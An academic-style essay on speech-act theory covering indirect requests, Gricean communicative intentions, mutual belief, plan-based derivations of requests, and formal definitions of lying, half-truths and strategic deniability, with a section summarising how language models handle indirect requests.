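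Bara and colleagues studied children because adults almost always understand indirect requests correctly, which makes it hard to tell which ones are difficult. They argued that if Searle is right that H gets to the request by way of the literal act, children should find every indirect request harder than a direct one, whereas if Gibbs is right, only unconventional ones should be harder. They instead distinguish simple acts, which H can place at once in a familiar kind of exchange, from complex acts, which need a longer chain of inference, and they apply this distinction to irony and deceit as well. For requests, their prediction is close to Gibbs's, so the same evidence can hardly distinguish the two accounts.

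Most of the studies Bara and Bucciarelli review favour these two views over Searle's. Shatz watched children aged 1 year 7 months to 2 years 4 months playing with their mothers at home, and found that the children understood "Can you shut the door?" and "Are there any more suitcases?" Reeder found that children of two and a half to three took "I want you to do that" and "Would you mind doing that?" to have the same force. In Bara and Bucciarelli's own study, children of that age easily understood "Would you like to sit down?" but had trouble understanding "It's raining" as a refusal of the suggestion "Let's go out and play".

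Garvey reported a contrary case in which a mother pointed to a picture and asked her 32-month-old "You see what this little boy is doing?", and the child just said "Yeah". Garvey took this as a sign that indirect requests are difficult. Bara and colleagues reply that the child had no reason to describe a picture that the mother could see, and that Garvey admitted not knowing what the mother wanted.

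Allen and Hinkelman go further, claiming on anecdotal evidence that children first learn "Can you pass the salt?" as a request and may learn the question much later. If so, their understanding can't start from the literal act. But Shatz concluded that very young children map the language they hear onto familiar actions and objects. A toddler who shuts the door on hearing "shut" and "door" need not have recognized either a convention or an intention.

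### Language models

The text used to train language models contains many examples of "Can you...?" as a request. So, as Lombardi and Lenci (2024) point out in *Large Language Models and Theory of Mind*, a model might interpret indirect requests correctly either because it represents what the speaker believes and wants or because it has learned patterns and idioms.

One way to separate inference from convention is to keep the words the same and change the situation. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, put the same Korean utterance into two conversations, one where it was direct and one where it was indirect. Most models did significantly worse on the indirect version, with Claude 3 Opus the exception. Another way is to compare conventional forms with unconventional ones. Orsini and Brunato, in *Direct and Indirect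 Interpretations of Speech Acts* (2025), did this in Italian and found that models handled conventional forms relatively well, while their success with unconventional ones depended more on model size. Both results would be expected if models rely heavily on learned form.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, tested eight models that take pictures as well as text. Each of the 102 items consisted of a picture of a situation, an utterance and four possible interpretations. The average scores were:

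| Kind of request | Example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Can you open the window? | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | I wish we had some fresh air. | 85% | 58% |
| Mild hint | The air feels stuffy. | 45% | 50% |

The averages include some weak models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both of which now have successors, together scored 70% on the English mild hints and 75% on the Korean ones, where guessing would score 25%. A convention about wording can't explain these scores, because mild hints were designed to contain neither a conventional request form nor any mention of the requested action.

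Kim and colleagues also tested the models with the pictures shuffled, so that each utterance came with an unrelated scene. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 93% to 80% in English and from 88% to 81% in Korean, and GPT-5.2's fell from 82% to 73% in English and from 78% to 65% in Korean. Kim and colleagues take the drop as proof that the models need the picture, but the models still chose the right answer most of the time when the scene was wrong, so they must have got much of it from the utterance and the four options. In one item, a student asks to borrow notes to catch up, and one of the options is that she wants to borrow the notes to catch up.

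Models that act on requests show a similar weakness. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested systems that search and manage email on reworded versions of users' requests. Indirect wording lowered performance in all six combinations of model and system, significantly in five, while formal wording had a significant effect in only two. The most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was no less sensitive to style than the others. The drop with indirect wording may not be a failure to infer intentions, because the indirect versions left out the original main verb in 16% to 40% of cases. A system that finds emails by matching words would do worse without that verb even if it had correctly inferred what the user wanted.

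The clearest evidence that models rely on form comes from cases where the form of a remark does not match the speaker's intention. *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) tested whether assistants that process sound and video can tell when a user needs something. Each model sometimes responded when nobody wanted anything from it. Every model made this error more often than its own average when the remark was a question, an imperative or a complaint, by a mean of 11.5 percentage points. Some of these remarks came from a television or from people in the background, and others were meant for someone else. The models also scored 7 to 8 points below their own averages on real requests that users made indirectly.

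A person who hears an actor on television ask for the salt does not pass it, because the actor has no intentions towards the viewer. An assistant that responds has recognized the form of a request without identifying whose plan it belongs to. So success with "Can you...?" is poor evidence that a model infers intentions. Success with mild hints is better evidence, but it doesn't show how much the model took from the words. Lombardi and Lenci propose a more direct test, in which the right interpretation of an indirect request depends on a character's false belief, so a model that knew only the usual meaning of the words would give the wrong answer.

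## Which intentions must be open to the hearer

In the conclusion of their 1980 paper, Perrault and Allen admit a weakness in their definition of INFORM. Its body, B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P))), requires only that H recognize that S wants H to know P. S can therefore satisfy the definition while hiding from H that S wanted this intention to be recognized. Philosophers discussing Grice's analysis of meaning had already found such cases.

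### Evidence arranged for a watcher

*Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (Strawson, 1964) describes a case in which S wants H to believe P and arranges convincing-looking evidence for P where H is bound to see it. S knows that H is watching, but H does not know that S knows. Strawson does not specify the evidence, but P could be "it is raining", and S could pour water over an umbrella and leave it in the hall.

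H saw where the water on the umbrella came from, so H does not take it as evidence of rain. But H can tell that S wants H to believe that it is raining, and H has general grounds for thinking that S would not want this unless it were true. H therefore concludes that it is raining. S planned all of this, intending H to believe that it is raining, to recognize that intention, and to have that recognition as a reason for the belief. These are all the intentions that Grice's 1957 analysis requires.

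S has also achieved the body of INFORM, but S has not told H that it is raining. H thinks S is secretly trying to make H believe this, and S has done nothing to correct that impression. According to Strawson, S has not even tried to communicate with H, because S did not try to make H see the act as an attempt to let H know something. If each could plainly see the other, and each knew this, pouring the water would be more like a move in a game of charades.

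An example by Dennis Stampe, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, shows why someone might want to do this. An employee playing bridge against his boss wants the boss to win and to know that he wants it. An open signal would displease the boss, so when the employee gets a good hand, he smiles in a way that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous smile of pleasure. He expects the boss to notice that the smile is faked, conclude that the employee hoped it would pass as genuine, and stop bidding. The boss then gets the information without the employee having told him anything.

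Strawson's remedy was to require that S also intend H to recognize that S intended H to recognize that S wants H to believe P. Perrault and Allen's general definition of performing a speech act includes a similar condition, that S must intend H to recognize that S meant H to infer what S wants, but their INFORM operator does not. Strawson doubted whether one more intention would be enough.

### Schiffer's series

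S can satisfy Strawson's condition and still hide an intention from H, by wanting H to think that S is playing the umbrella trick. Suppose S lets H find out that S knows H is watching, but pretends not to know that H has found out. H now recognizes that S wants H to believe that it is raining, and that S meant H to recognize this. S intended both recognitions, so S has the intention that Strawson added. But S is hiding that intention, and H still thinks that S is playing a trick.

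A further condition would exclude this case too, but S could then want H to think that S is playing the second trick. The pattern looks like this:

| Intention | Formula | Case in which S has it but hides it |
|---|---|---|
| S wants H to know P | W(S, KNOW(H, P)) | Grice's handkerchief, left near the scene of a murder |
| S wants H to recognize this | W(S, B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P)))) | the umbrella; the smile at bridge |
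| S wants H to recognize that as well | W(S, B(H, W(S, B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P)))))) | S wants H to think that S is playing the umbrella trick |

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer made this argument in a 1972 book. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first argued that Grice's three conditions had to become five, not four, and then that longer lists would fail in the same way. Few people would try the more complicated tricks, but a definition of telling that allowed any of them would be wrong in principle.

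### Mutual belief

Schiffer's solution was to require that S intend to make S's intention mutual knowledge, which is like mutual belief but with knowledge in place of belief. For example, two people facing each other across a table with a candle on it have mutual knowledge that the candle is there. In the bridge game, the boss does not know that the employee meant him to see through the smile, so the employee's intention is not mutual knowledge.

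Perrault and Allen accepted this solution and pointed to work that extended their definitions accordingly. The version that Cohen and Levesque use in *Speech Acts and Rationality* (1985) is one-sided. BMB(H, S, P) means that H believes that P is mutually believed by H and S:

BMB(H, S, P) = B(H, P ∧ BMB(S, H, P))

The operator BMB appears in its own definition with the two parties exchanged. Expanding the definition repeatedly gives B(H, P), B(H, B(S, P)), B(H, B(S, B(H, P))) and so on. These are all beliefs of H's, so H can be wrong. For example, if S was wearing headphones when the loudspeaker announced a delay, H may believe that the delay is mutually believed when S doesn't know about it. Mutual knowledge, in Cohen and Levesque's definition, requires P to be true and both BMB(H, S, P) and BMB(S, H, P) to hold.

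With this operator, the body of INFORM becomes BMB(H, S, W(S, KNOW(H, P))), which excludes all the tricks. In the umbrella case, H believes that S wants H to know that it is raining, but does not believe that S believes that H has recognized this, so the series breaks at its third member. In the second trick it breaks at the fifth, where H would have to believe that S believes that H believes that S believes that H has recognized what S wants. More elaborate tricks break the series at later members.

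### The objection that nobody has infinitely many beliefs

Mutual belief stops the regress of conditions by putting an infinite series of beliefs into a single condition. Clark and Marshall (1981) point out in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* that if speakers had to check every belief in such a series before using a phrase such as "the cold asparagus", they would need infinite time to choose it, but people choose such phrases in a few seconds.

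Schiffer called the regress harmless because ordinary knowledge has one too. Someone who knows that Berlin is in Germany arguably also knows that they know it, and so on, without having an endless series of thoughts. On this view, people have a disposition to draw the next inference if they need it. Cohen and Levesque's operators follow the same idea, since they describe what follows from an agent's beliefs rather than what the agent actively believes. These replies, like the looped data structure in Cohen's dissertation, address how the series is stored but leave open what entitles H to all of it. Usually this will be a situation like the one with the candle, in which both parties can see that both can see.

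Grice preferred to avoid the infinite series by forbidding S to have hidden intentions of this kind. He also considered saying that intentions eventually become too complicated for anyone to have, but this does not fix where the series stops, and it makes the definition of communication depend on how clever people are. Bach and Harnish wondered why a definition should forbid these deceptions but allow ordinary lying. One answer is that a liar hides their disbelief in the statement but is open about wanting H to believe it, so a liar does tell H something.

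Bach and Harnish's analysis uses a reflexive intention, one that S intends H to recognize as intended to be recognized. The linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that nobody could grasp an intention that includes the intention that it be recognized, because spelling out its content means putting the intention inside itself, which gives an infinitely long formula. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, replied that people can often understand a description of a thought without spelling the thought out. For example, someone who has no idea what Mary said can still understand "Peter believes what Mary said". But Recanati could not find a suitable description for the reflexive intention, so he abandoned that kind of intention.

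He replaced it with a more exact version of Grice's ban. An intention is "default reflexive" if S has no intention that conflicts with any of the infinitely many intentions that a truly reflexive one would imply. S can easily meet this condition because it only requires S to lack certain intentions, even if there are infinitely many of them. Schiffer then found another loophole, in which S hides nothing but wants H to believe, falsely, that S is hiding something. Recanati closed it by also requiring S to intend H to recognize the intention as open, and by requiring this further intention to be default reflexive.

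An advantage of Recanati's account is that H can assume S is being open unless there is some sign of concealment, which is presumably how hearers behave. Its disadvantage for a planning theory is that S cannot plan to achieve an absence of intentions, whereas BMB(H, S, P) can be the effect of an operator.

Recanati also argued that Grice's third condition, that H's recognition of S's intention should be H's reason for the response, is too strict. Suppose H has lost sight of S in a crowd, and S calls out "I am here". H learns where S is from the sound of the voice, whether or not H works out what S intended, but S has surely told H something. By the same reasoning, Herod would communicate with Salome by showing her John the Baptist's head. If Recanati is right, S's intention has to be open, but H's belief does not have to depend on recognizing it.

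### Goals and persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque used mutual belief to derive speech acts from principles of rational action. In place of W, they used a goal operator, GOAL(X, P), which means that P follows from what X has chosen to bring about. They assumed that agents resolve conflicts among their desires before adopting goals, and that agents don't adopt goals they believe to be impossible. Anything an agent believes to be inevitable counts as one of its goals, but this only means that agents plan around what they can't change.

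A persistent goal is one to which the agent has some commitment. P-GOAL(X, P) holds if X has P as a goal and will not give it up before believing either that P is true or that nothing X does will ever make it true. From this and some assumptions about competence, Cohen and Levesque prove that if X has P as a persistent goal and is competent to achieve it, then eventually either P becomes true or X comes to believe that X can't achieve it. The proof assumes that the world is "fair", so that X eventually gets a chance to act.

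Three years later they published a successor, *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, which also appeared in Cohen, Morgan and Pollack's collection *Intentions in Communication* (1990). The new version rests on a formal account of intention that Cohen and Levesque developed at length in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In that account, an intention is a persistent goal that the agent keeps until it is achieved, known to be impossible or no longer relevant. The last condition matters for requests. If S asks H to find a pen and then says "Never mind, I've got one", H should stop looking. Under the 1985 definition, H would have to keep looking until H had found a pen or believed that finding one was impossible.

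### Deriving a request

The derivation starts from the effect of an imperative. Suppose it is mutually known that H is paying attention to S, and S tells H to do ACT. DONE(H, ACT) means that H has just done it. The result is:

BMB(H, S, GOAL(S, B(H, GOAL(S, P-GOAL(H, DONE(H, ACT))))))

In words, H believes it is mutually believed that S's goal is for H to think that S's goal is for H to become committed to doing ACT. Four steps lead from this to a request. Each line below gives something that H believes is mutually believed.

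| Step | S's goal is that... | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H should think that S wants H to be committed to ACT | the effect of the imperative |
| 2 | H should be committed to ACT | S is sincere about S's goals |
| 3 | H will eventually do ACT or come to think it impossible | agents pursue persistent goals, and H is competent to perform H's own actions |
| 4 | H will eventually do ACT | no action is ruled out for ever |

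Cohen and Levesque define a helpful agent as one that adopts as a persistent goal any action someone else wants it to do, unless the agent has a goal of not doing that action. If H is helpful in this sense, H becomes committed to ACT and eventually does it.

Cohen and Levesque use REQUEST as a name for the move from step 1 to step 4, together with the conditions it depends on. A request that H refuses is still a request, because step 4 concerns only what S wants. The 1980 operator had difficulty with refusals because its effect was that H wants to do the action.

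Most of Searle's conditions on requesting follow from the derivation. Step 4 specifies a future act by H, step 3 includes H's ability, and S's sincerity allows step 2. The derivation also meets Grice's requirement, since H acts partly because S's goal is mutually recognized. It fits least well with the condition that it should not be obvious that H will do the act anyway. Cohen and Levesque trace this condition to the rule that agents can drop persistent goals once they have achieved them. But if H is already on the way to shut the door, the door is not yet shut, so the rule does not make it pointless to ask.

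The ability condition is also easy to satisfy, because it applies to H's own basic actions, which H can always perform. For requests to bring about some result, Cohen and Levesque need a separate summary, which requires a mutual belief that H will always eventually find a way to achieve it. The derivation also starts with mutual knowledge that H is attending, so it does not cover a note on the fridge that reads "Please buy milk".

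### "Go jump in the lake"

If Cohen and Levesque had written only that an imperative makes S's goal mutually believed, every imperative would be a request, including "Go jump in the lake". Their longer formula requires H to get from step 1 to step 2, which takes sincerity. S is sincere about a proposition if, whenever S's goal is for H to believe it, S's goal is for H to know it. H can know it only if it is true.

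Suppose it is mutually believed that the lake is freezing, or that H is wearing a best suit. Nobody has plainly objectionable goals, so it is also mutually believed that S does not want H to jump in. S appears to want H to believe that S wants H to jump in, but S cannot want H to know this, because it is false. S is therefore not sincere, and H does not reach step 2. The result is the same if there is no lake, because S knows that H would not adopt an impossible goal. The derivation blocks the request but does not yield what S meant, which Cohen and Levesque suggest may depend more on S's tone of voice than on the words.

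The theory correctly predicts that H derives no request from "Go jump in the lake", but the formula in step 1 wrongly credits S with the goal of making H think that S wants H to jump in. The theory also uses the same test to decide whether S is sincere and whether S has made a request. Suppose S says "Do stay for dinner" and hopes that H will decline. If H doesn't notice, H believes that the sincerity condition holds and derives a request. If H does notice, H derives no request, as in the lake example. But S did invite H to stay, however halfheartedly, whereas the speaker in the lake example made no request.

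### Does the hearer need to know which act it was?

Cohen and Levesque concluded that H does not need to recognize speech acts at all. They pointed out that Perrault and Allen's REQUEST operator was redundant. Once H recognizes that S wants the salt passed, H has everything needed to decide whether to pass it, so also concluding that S has requested it adds nothing. In the 1985 derivation, H likewise gets from S's goal to H's own action without classifying the utterance.

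The claim that H need not identify which act S performed seems right for many ordinary remarks. Strawson's example of a warning is "The ice over there is very thin", said to a skater. A skater who sees that S wants them to know of the danger and keep away need not decide whether the remark was a warning, a piece of advice or a statement of fact. The claim also makes it easier to deal with acts that take several utterances and single utterances that do several things. Cohen and Levesque themselves thought that recognizing acts would probably still be useful, because H can then apply a stored summary.

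Bach and Harnish disagree less than they seem to. For them, communication succeeds when H identifies the attitude S is expressing, and the type of attitude determines the type of act. An H who has identified the attitude has therefore also identified the act, even if H has no name for it.

The claim is weaker where two acts share a goal. Strawson notes that "Don't go" can be an entreaty rather than a request or an order. S wants H to stay in all three cases, so step 4 is the same, but a soldier who ignores an order is in a different position from a friend who ignores an entreaty. H has to know about S's authority and how S is using it. Cohen and Levesque could add such facts to the conditions of a summary, but then H would be distinguishing acts after all.

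Some acts do not depend on the speaker's intentions. A poker player who says "check" while meaning to bet has still checked. The other players need to recognize this, regardless of what they think the player wanted, because it determines who plays next.

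## Lies and misleading statements as plans

A lie works only if H recognizes that S wants H to believe the statement but does not recognize that S disbelieves it. Perrault and Allen's 1980 operators show how S can plan a lie, though they were not designed with lies in mind.

### Planning a lie

Suppose S and H are waiting for a train that S believes to be an hour late. S wants H's company on the platform and expects H to go home on learning of the delay. Let P be "the train is on time". Working backwards, S plans as follows:

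1. The goal is B(H, P), because H will stay if H believes that the train is on time.
2. DECIDE TO BELIEVE(H, S, P) has this effect. Its precondition is B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P))), that H believes that S wants H to know P.
3. S.INFORM(S, H, P) brings this about and has no preconditions, so S can simply say "The train is on time."

An honest speaker would say the same words as the liar for the same purpose, but the honest speaker's plan includes INFORM(S, H, P), which has the precondition KNOW(S, P). The liar can't satisfy this precondition but doesn't need to, because an indicative sentence is enough to get H to decide whether to believe P.

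H takes the utterance to be an ordinary INFORM. Speakers normally believe that the preconditions of an INFORM hold, so H concludes B(S, P). If H also thinks S is well placed to know, H comes to believe P. The lie depends on H's false conclusion about what S believes.

H also wrongly believes that S has the goal KNOW(H, P), defined as P ∧ B(H, P). S wants only B(H, P), which makes S insincere by Cohen and Levesque's definition. If H noticed that S believes the train is late, H would not carry out step 2, but S's plan needs no extra action to hide this belief. S deceives H by informing H when the precondition that H assumes does not hold.

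Under Perrault and Allen's general definition, the lie is still an act of informing, because S need only intend H to infer that S wants H to know P. But H then attributes to S an intention that S does not have, so "recognize" in the definition can mean only "come to believe".

Some liars do not expect H to believe P. In an example by the philosopher James Mahon, a crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, but the agent does not know he has been found out. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organization. The agent knows this is false, so the boss wants him to believe only that the boss believes it. The boss's plan, like a teacher's plan in asking an exam question, does not include the hearer's decision to believe what is said.

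### A logic of dishonesty

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define lies and related acts in a logic of belief, intention and communication. With W for their intention operator and C(S, H, P) for "S communicates P to H", their main definitions are:

| Act | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sincere statement meant to convince | C(S, H, P) ∧ B(S, P) ∧ W(S, B(H, P)) |
| Lie about P | C(S, H, P) ∧ B(S, ¬P) ∧ W(S, B(H, P)) |
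| Lie about S's own belief | C(S, H, P) ∧ B(S, ¬P) ∧ W(S, B(H, B(S, P))) |
| Bullshit | C(S, H, P) ∧ ¬B(S, P) ∧ ¬B(S, ¬P) |
| Withholding information | ¬C(S, H, P) ∧ B(S, P) ∧ W(S, ¬B(H, P)) |

The crime boss lies about his own belief. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "bullshit" for statements made without concern for whether they are true. For example, a financial consultant who is paid by the hour might recommend buying stocks with no idea whether this is a good strategy. A bullshitter may or may not want to convince the listener. A salesman on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about does want the customer to believe him.

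The formula for bullshit captures ignorance better than indifference. A salesman who believes that the product is good, but would have praised it even if he didn't, is sincere by these definitions, although Frankfurt's description seems to fit him.

In this logic, if S communicates P and wants H to believe it, S is exactly one of sincere, lying or bullshitting, because S either believes P, believes ¬P or believes neither. One lie among several true statements makes their conjunction a lie. Two statements that are each bullshit can also together be a lie. Suppose S knows that only one train leaves from gate 7 but has no idea which. If S says that the Montreal train leaves from gate 7 and that the Windsor train does too, each statement alone is bullshit. But S believes that they can't both be true, so if S wants H to believe both, the pair is a lie.

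S cannot lie without believing that S is lying, and cannot bullshit about S's own beliefs. Both results follow from the assumption that agents always know what they believe and don't believe. People know their own beliefs less well, and someone asked whether they believe in ghosts may well answer without having a settled view.

Whether S has lied depends only on S, but deceiving H also depends on the result, as with Austin's perlocutionary acts. Sakama and colleagues therefore define deceiving by lying as a lie that causes H to believe P. This definition is slightly too weak for their purposes, because they describe deception as causing a false belief, and a lie can turn out to be true. In that case H has a true belief about P, though H is still wrong about what S believes.

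The operator C covers any way in which S informs H, with or without words, and the logic does not analyse it further. So the formulas don't determine whether Strawson's arranged evidence, the dripping umbrella, would be a lie. Sakama and colleagues describe a stricter, earlier logic by O'Neill, in which S communicates P only if S and H share a common belief that S intends to communicate P and to get H to believe that S believes it. The umbrella case doesn't meet this condition because H thinks S is acting secretly.

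### Rival definitions and hard cases

Philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. Sakama and colleagues follow Mahon in requiring this intention, but the definition in Jennifer Saul's 2012 book does not. On Saul's definition, S lies by saying something S believes to be false in a situation where S thinks speakers vouch for the truth of what they say. S must also not be making a linguistic mistake or speaking metaphorically, hyperbolically or ironically.

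Stokke's definition of lying in *Lying and Asserting* (2013) also does not require an intention to deceive. S lies to H if S says P to H, thereby proposes to make P common ground, and believes P to be false. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's sense, a proposition is common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Common ground resembles mutual belief, except that people can accept something for a while without believing it. Stokke's later work specifies an "official" common ground, to exclude remarks such as "Assume that Socrates is right", where the speaker asks for acceptance only during an argument.

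The definitions agree on most of the hard cases:

| Case | Saul | Stokke | Sakama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: S believes P, but P is false | not a lie | not a lie | not a lie |
| Accidental truth: S believes P is false and wants to convince H, but P is true | lie | lie | lie |
| Bald-faced lie: S believes P is false, and nobody is meant to be convinced | lie | lie | not a lie |
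| Bullshit: S has no belief about P | not a lie | not a lie | bullshit |
| Half-truth: S believes P, and wants H to draw a false conclusion from it | not a lie | not a lie | half-truth |

A plan-based theory can easily explain how a lie can be accidentally true. If S says that the train is on time while believing it is late, and the train then arrives on schedule, S still had a liar's plan, because planners check preconditions against their own beliefs. Ordinary judgments seem to fit this account. *Does lying require objective falsity?* reviews the experiments and reports that people who are simply asked whether the speaker lied tend not to require that the statement be false. Critics reply that this format inflates the number of "lied" answers because people take the speaker's perspective.

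The definitions differ on bald-faced lies. In an example that Stokke adapts from Thomas Carson, a student accused of cheating tells the dean "I didn't cheat." Both know that the student cheated and that the dean never punishes anyone who has not admitted guilt. The student can't intend to convince the dean, yet most people would call the remark a lie. In Stokke's explanation, the student wants to go on the record, and so proposes to make it common ground that there was no cheating.

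Harris (2020), in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, objects that the student can succeed without any change in the common ground. Suppose the dean replies that they both know the student's statement is false, but that there will be no punishment without a confession. The dean has refused to accept the statement even for the purposes of the conversation, but the student has still got the dean to treat it as true for disciplinary purposes, which is what they wanted.

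Harris defends a version of Grice's view, on which S must intend to convince H in order to assert something, and therefore holds that not all bald-faced lies are assertions. In some bald-faced lies, the speaker irrationally tries to deceive while believing the attempt will fail. Others are indirect speech acts, or conventional acts such as testifying, which depend on the rules of an institution, like a poker player's "check". Harris also doubts that the ordinary use of "lie" should settle the matter, since a theory of communication or of ethics might need a narrower concept.

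For a plan-based theory, it is more natural to divide the cases into kinds than to stretch the definition of lying. The student's plan relies on the dean's rule about confessions, which belongs in the plan as a fact about how the dean acts. The plan does not contain the step in which H decides to believe P, or even the goal B(H, B(S, P)). It explains why the student speaks, whether or not people call the statement a lie.

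Stokke's definition also has trouble with commands. Marsili (2021), in *Lies, Common Ground and Performative Utterances*, compares "I promise to clean the toilet" with "I command you to clean the toilet". S can lie by making the promise with no intention of keeping it, but S does not lie by giving the command while expecting H to disobey. A successful command nevertheless puts it into the common ground that H will clean the toilet. A third person can then say "When you clean the toilet, you should use this tiny sponge" without puzzling anyone. If giving the command amounts to proposing that H will clean the toilet, Stokke's definition wrongly counts it as a lie when S expects H to disobey. One might reply that "I command you..." is true, since saying it makes it so. Marsili points out that, by the same reasoning, insincere promises and oaths would not be lies either.

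The plan-based theory easily distinguishes a command from a lie, because a REQUEST is meant to affect what H wants and an INFORM is meant to affect what H believes. Insincere promises are harder to account for because the theory does not cover promises, even though the speaker intends H to believe something false about the future.

### Misleading with the truth

Sakama and colleagues illustrate half-truths with John, who wants to marry Mary. He tells her truthfully that he has a permanent position at a company (P), and does not mention that the company is almost bankrupt. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income (Q), which he believes to be false. Their definition has these parts:

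- **Sincerity:** S communicates P, believes it and wants H to believe it.
- **Expected inference:** B(S, B(H, P → Q)), so S believes that H will take P to imply Q.
- **Deceptive aim:** B(S, ¬Q) ∧ W(S, B(H, Q)).
- **Room for the aim:** ¬B(S, B(H, Q)), so S does not think that H already believes Q.
- **Silence:** ¬C(S, H, ¬Q).

The definition doesn't specify whether S intends H to notice that S wants H to believe Q. In plan-based terms, this intention distinguishes a misleading implicature from a misleading fact. John's job is a misleading fact, since Mary could reach the same conclusion if she had learned about it from someone else. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer 2022) gives an example of a misleading implicature. Kevin finds an empty cigarette packet in the rubbish and confronts his wife Sally, who smokes in secret. She says "Evelyn was here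 yesterday, and she is a smoker." Both statements are true, but the packet is Sally's. Sally intends Kevin to see that she is answering him, and so to recognize that she wants him to think the packet is Evelyn's.

Let P be what Sally says and Q be "the packet is Evelyn's". Kevin starts by believing that Sally wants him to believe P. He can infer that she wants him to believe Q, provided that he thinks she expects him to connect the two, by the rule that Perrault and Allen added for "John asked me to ask you to leave". If she intends him to recognize this, she has achieved the body of INFORM(S, H, Q). She has then informed Kevin that the packet is Evelyn's, by the 1980 definition of performing a speech act, just as someone who says "Do you know that the train is late?" can inform H that it is late. Since she believes Q is false, her indirect statement is insincere in the same way as a lie.

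Most philosophers, including Saul and Stokke, would say that Sally misled Kevin but did not lie, because lying requires her to say something she believes to be false. Stokke's argument is that a speaker who only implies something can retreat from it. If Rebecca asks Dennis whether he is going to a party, and he says "I have to work", he can later point out that he never said he wasn't going.

Wiegmann and colleagues doubt that this defence would help him much. Unless Dennis meant that he wasn't going, his reply would not address the question. They contrast his reply with one in a case discussed by Saul, in which a dying woman asks a doctor how her son is. The doctor saw the son the day before and knows that he has since been killed, but answers "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine." That reply would make sense even from a doctor who knew nothing more, so the doctor is committed to less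 than Dennis is.

To find out what ordinary speakers count as lying, Wiegmann and colleagues recruited 402 people online and analysed the answers of 371. All the participants read the same fourteen stories, but in different versions. The speaker told an outright lie in one group's version and the truth in another's. The other 185 participants read versions in which the speaker said something true that carried a false implicature. In one story, Robert tells friends that he saw Ben, a married man, kissing a woman in a hotel bar, but doesn't mention that she was Ben's wife. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the speaker had lied, on a scale from 1 to 7.

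Ten of the fourteen implicatures scored significantly above the midpoint of 4, three did not differ from it, and one scored below it. Robert's remark averaged 5.05. The lowest score, 3.14, was for a speaker who said "I believe that he has a girlfriend" while knowing that he did. Outright lies always scored higher than the corresponding implicatures, and individuals varied a great deal in how they judged the stories.

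The participants also rated how far the speaker had committed to the implied claim. Across the fourteen stories, these ratings predicted the lie ratings best (r = 0.87), ahead of whether the speaker had suggested the claim (0.79) and how likely the hearer was to believe it (0.68). The perceived falsity of the statement predicted them poorly (0.46). People largely denied that Robert's remark was factually false but still tended to call it a lie.

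The correlation with commitment is based on only fourteen stories. Participants may also have understood "committed himself to the claim" as little more than "claimed", which would make the link with lying less surprising. They could not answer that a speaker had misled without lying, though Wiegmann and colleagues cite another experiment that offered this option, and people there still counted most such cases as lies.

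In an earlier study by Weissman and Terkourafi, by contrast, the 20 participants rated eleven of fifteen deceptive implicatures below the midpoint. Wiegmann and colleagues note that the stories in that study did not state the speaker's motive, whereas theirs did. If that explains the difference, people are more willing to call a statement a lie when they know the speaker's plan, roughly as a plan-based account would predict.

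These judgments fit badly with the advice Sakama and colleagues give to dishonest agents. They recommend bullshit over lies, withholding information over bullshit, and half-truths over everything else, because a half-truth at least communicates something true. But in their own logic, S withholds information in every half-truth by keeping ¬Q from H, and also tries to make H believe Q, so it is odd to treat a half-truth as milder than just withholding information.

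### Deniability between opponents

Unlike a liar, a speaker who implies something false can later deny having meant it. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, examine when such a denial is plausible. Their main example is the testimony of Bronston, who said no when asked in court whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. Asked whether he had ever had any, he replied that his company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal Swiss account. The US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, holding that the lawyer should have asked a further question.

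Asher and Lascarides use the Bronston case to argue against the view that implicatures depend on cooperation. A hearer who reasons as Grice suggested assumes that the speaker is trying to give a true and informative answer. A lawyer who already suspects that Bronston had an account can't assume this, and so should not derive an answer from his reply. Yet everyone hears the reply as a "no", unlike "I'm six feet tall" or "I refuse to answer." Asher and Lascarides conclude that the implicature comes from rules of discourse, including a default rule that a remark connected to a question is normally an indirect answer to it.

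Plan inference offers another solution, since H needs only to work out what S wants H to think S is doing. The lawyer can see that Bronston wants his listeners to take the reply as an answer, whether or not he is cooperating. Asher and Lascarides anticipate this reply, and ask how the lawyer could recognize that intention if not through rules of discourse. Perrault and Allen would answer that no other plan explains why Bronston mentions the company. This seems adequate for Bronston's case, but it doesn't explain how the lawyer can tell whether Bronston will be able to deny that intention.

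Asher and Lascarides distinguish whether a hearer should believe a claim from whether the speaker is publicly committed to it. They call an implicature safe if the hearer can reliably treat it as a commitment. An outright "No" from Bronston would have been a safe commitment, however hard to believe. They test for safety with a signalling game, in which a speaker of unknown type sends a signal and a hearer chooses how to interpret it. Here Bronston is either evasive, meaning that he likes to mislead, or straightforward. The payoffs below list the lawyer's first and Bronston's second.

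| Bronston's type and reply | The lawyer takes it as "no" | The lawyer takes it as no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive, mentions the company | −2, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Straightforward, mentions the company | 2, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Evasive, refuses to answer | not possible | 0, −2 |
| Straightforward, refuses to answer | not possible | 0, −1 |

Let p be the probability that Bronston is evasive. Taking the reply as a "no" is worth −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p to the lawyer on average, and taking it as no answer is worth 0. So the lawyer should take the reply as a "no" if p is below one half. Asher and Lascarides think it normally is, because witnesses gain trust by answering questions.

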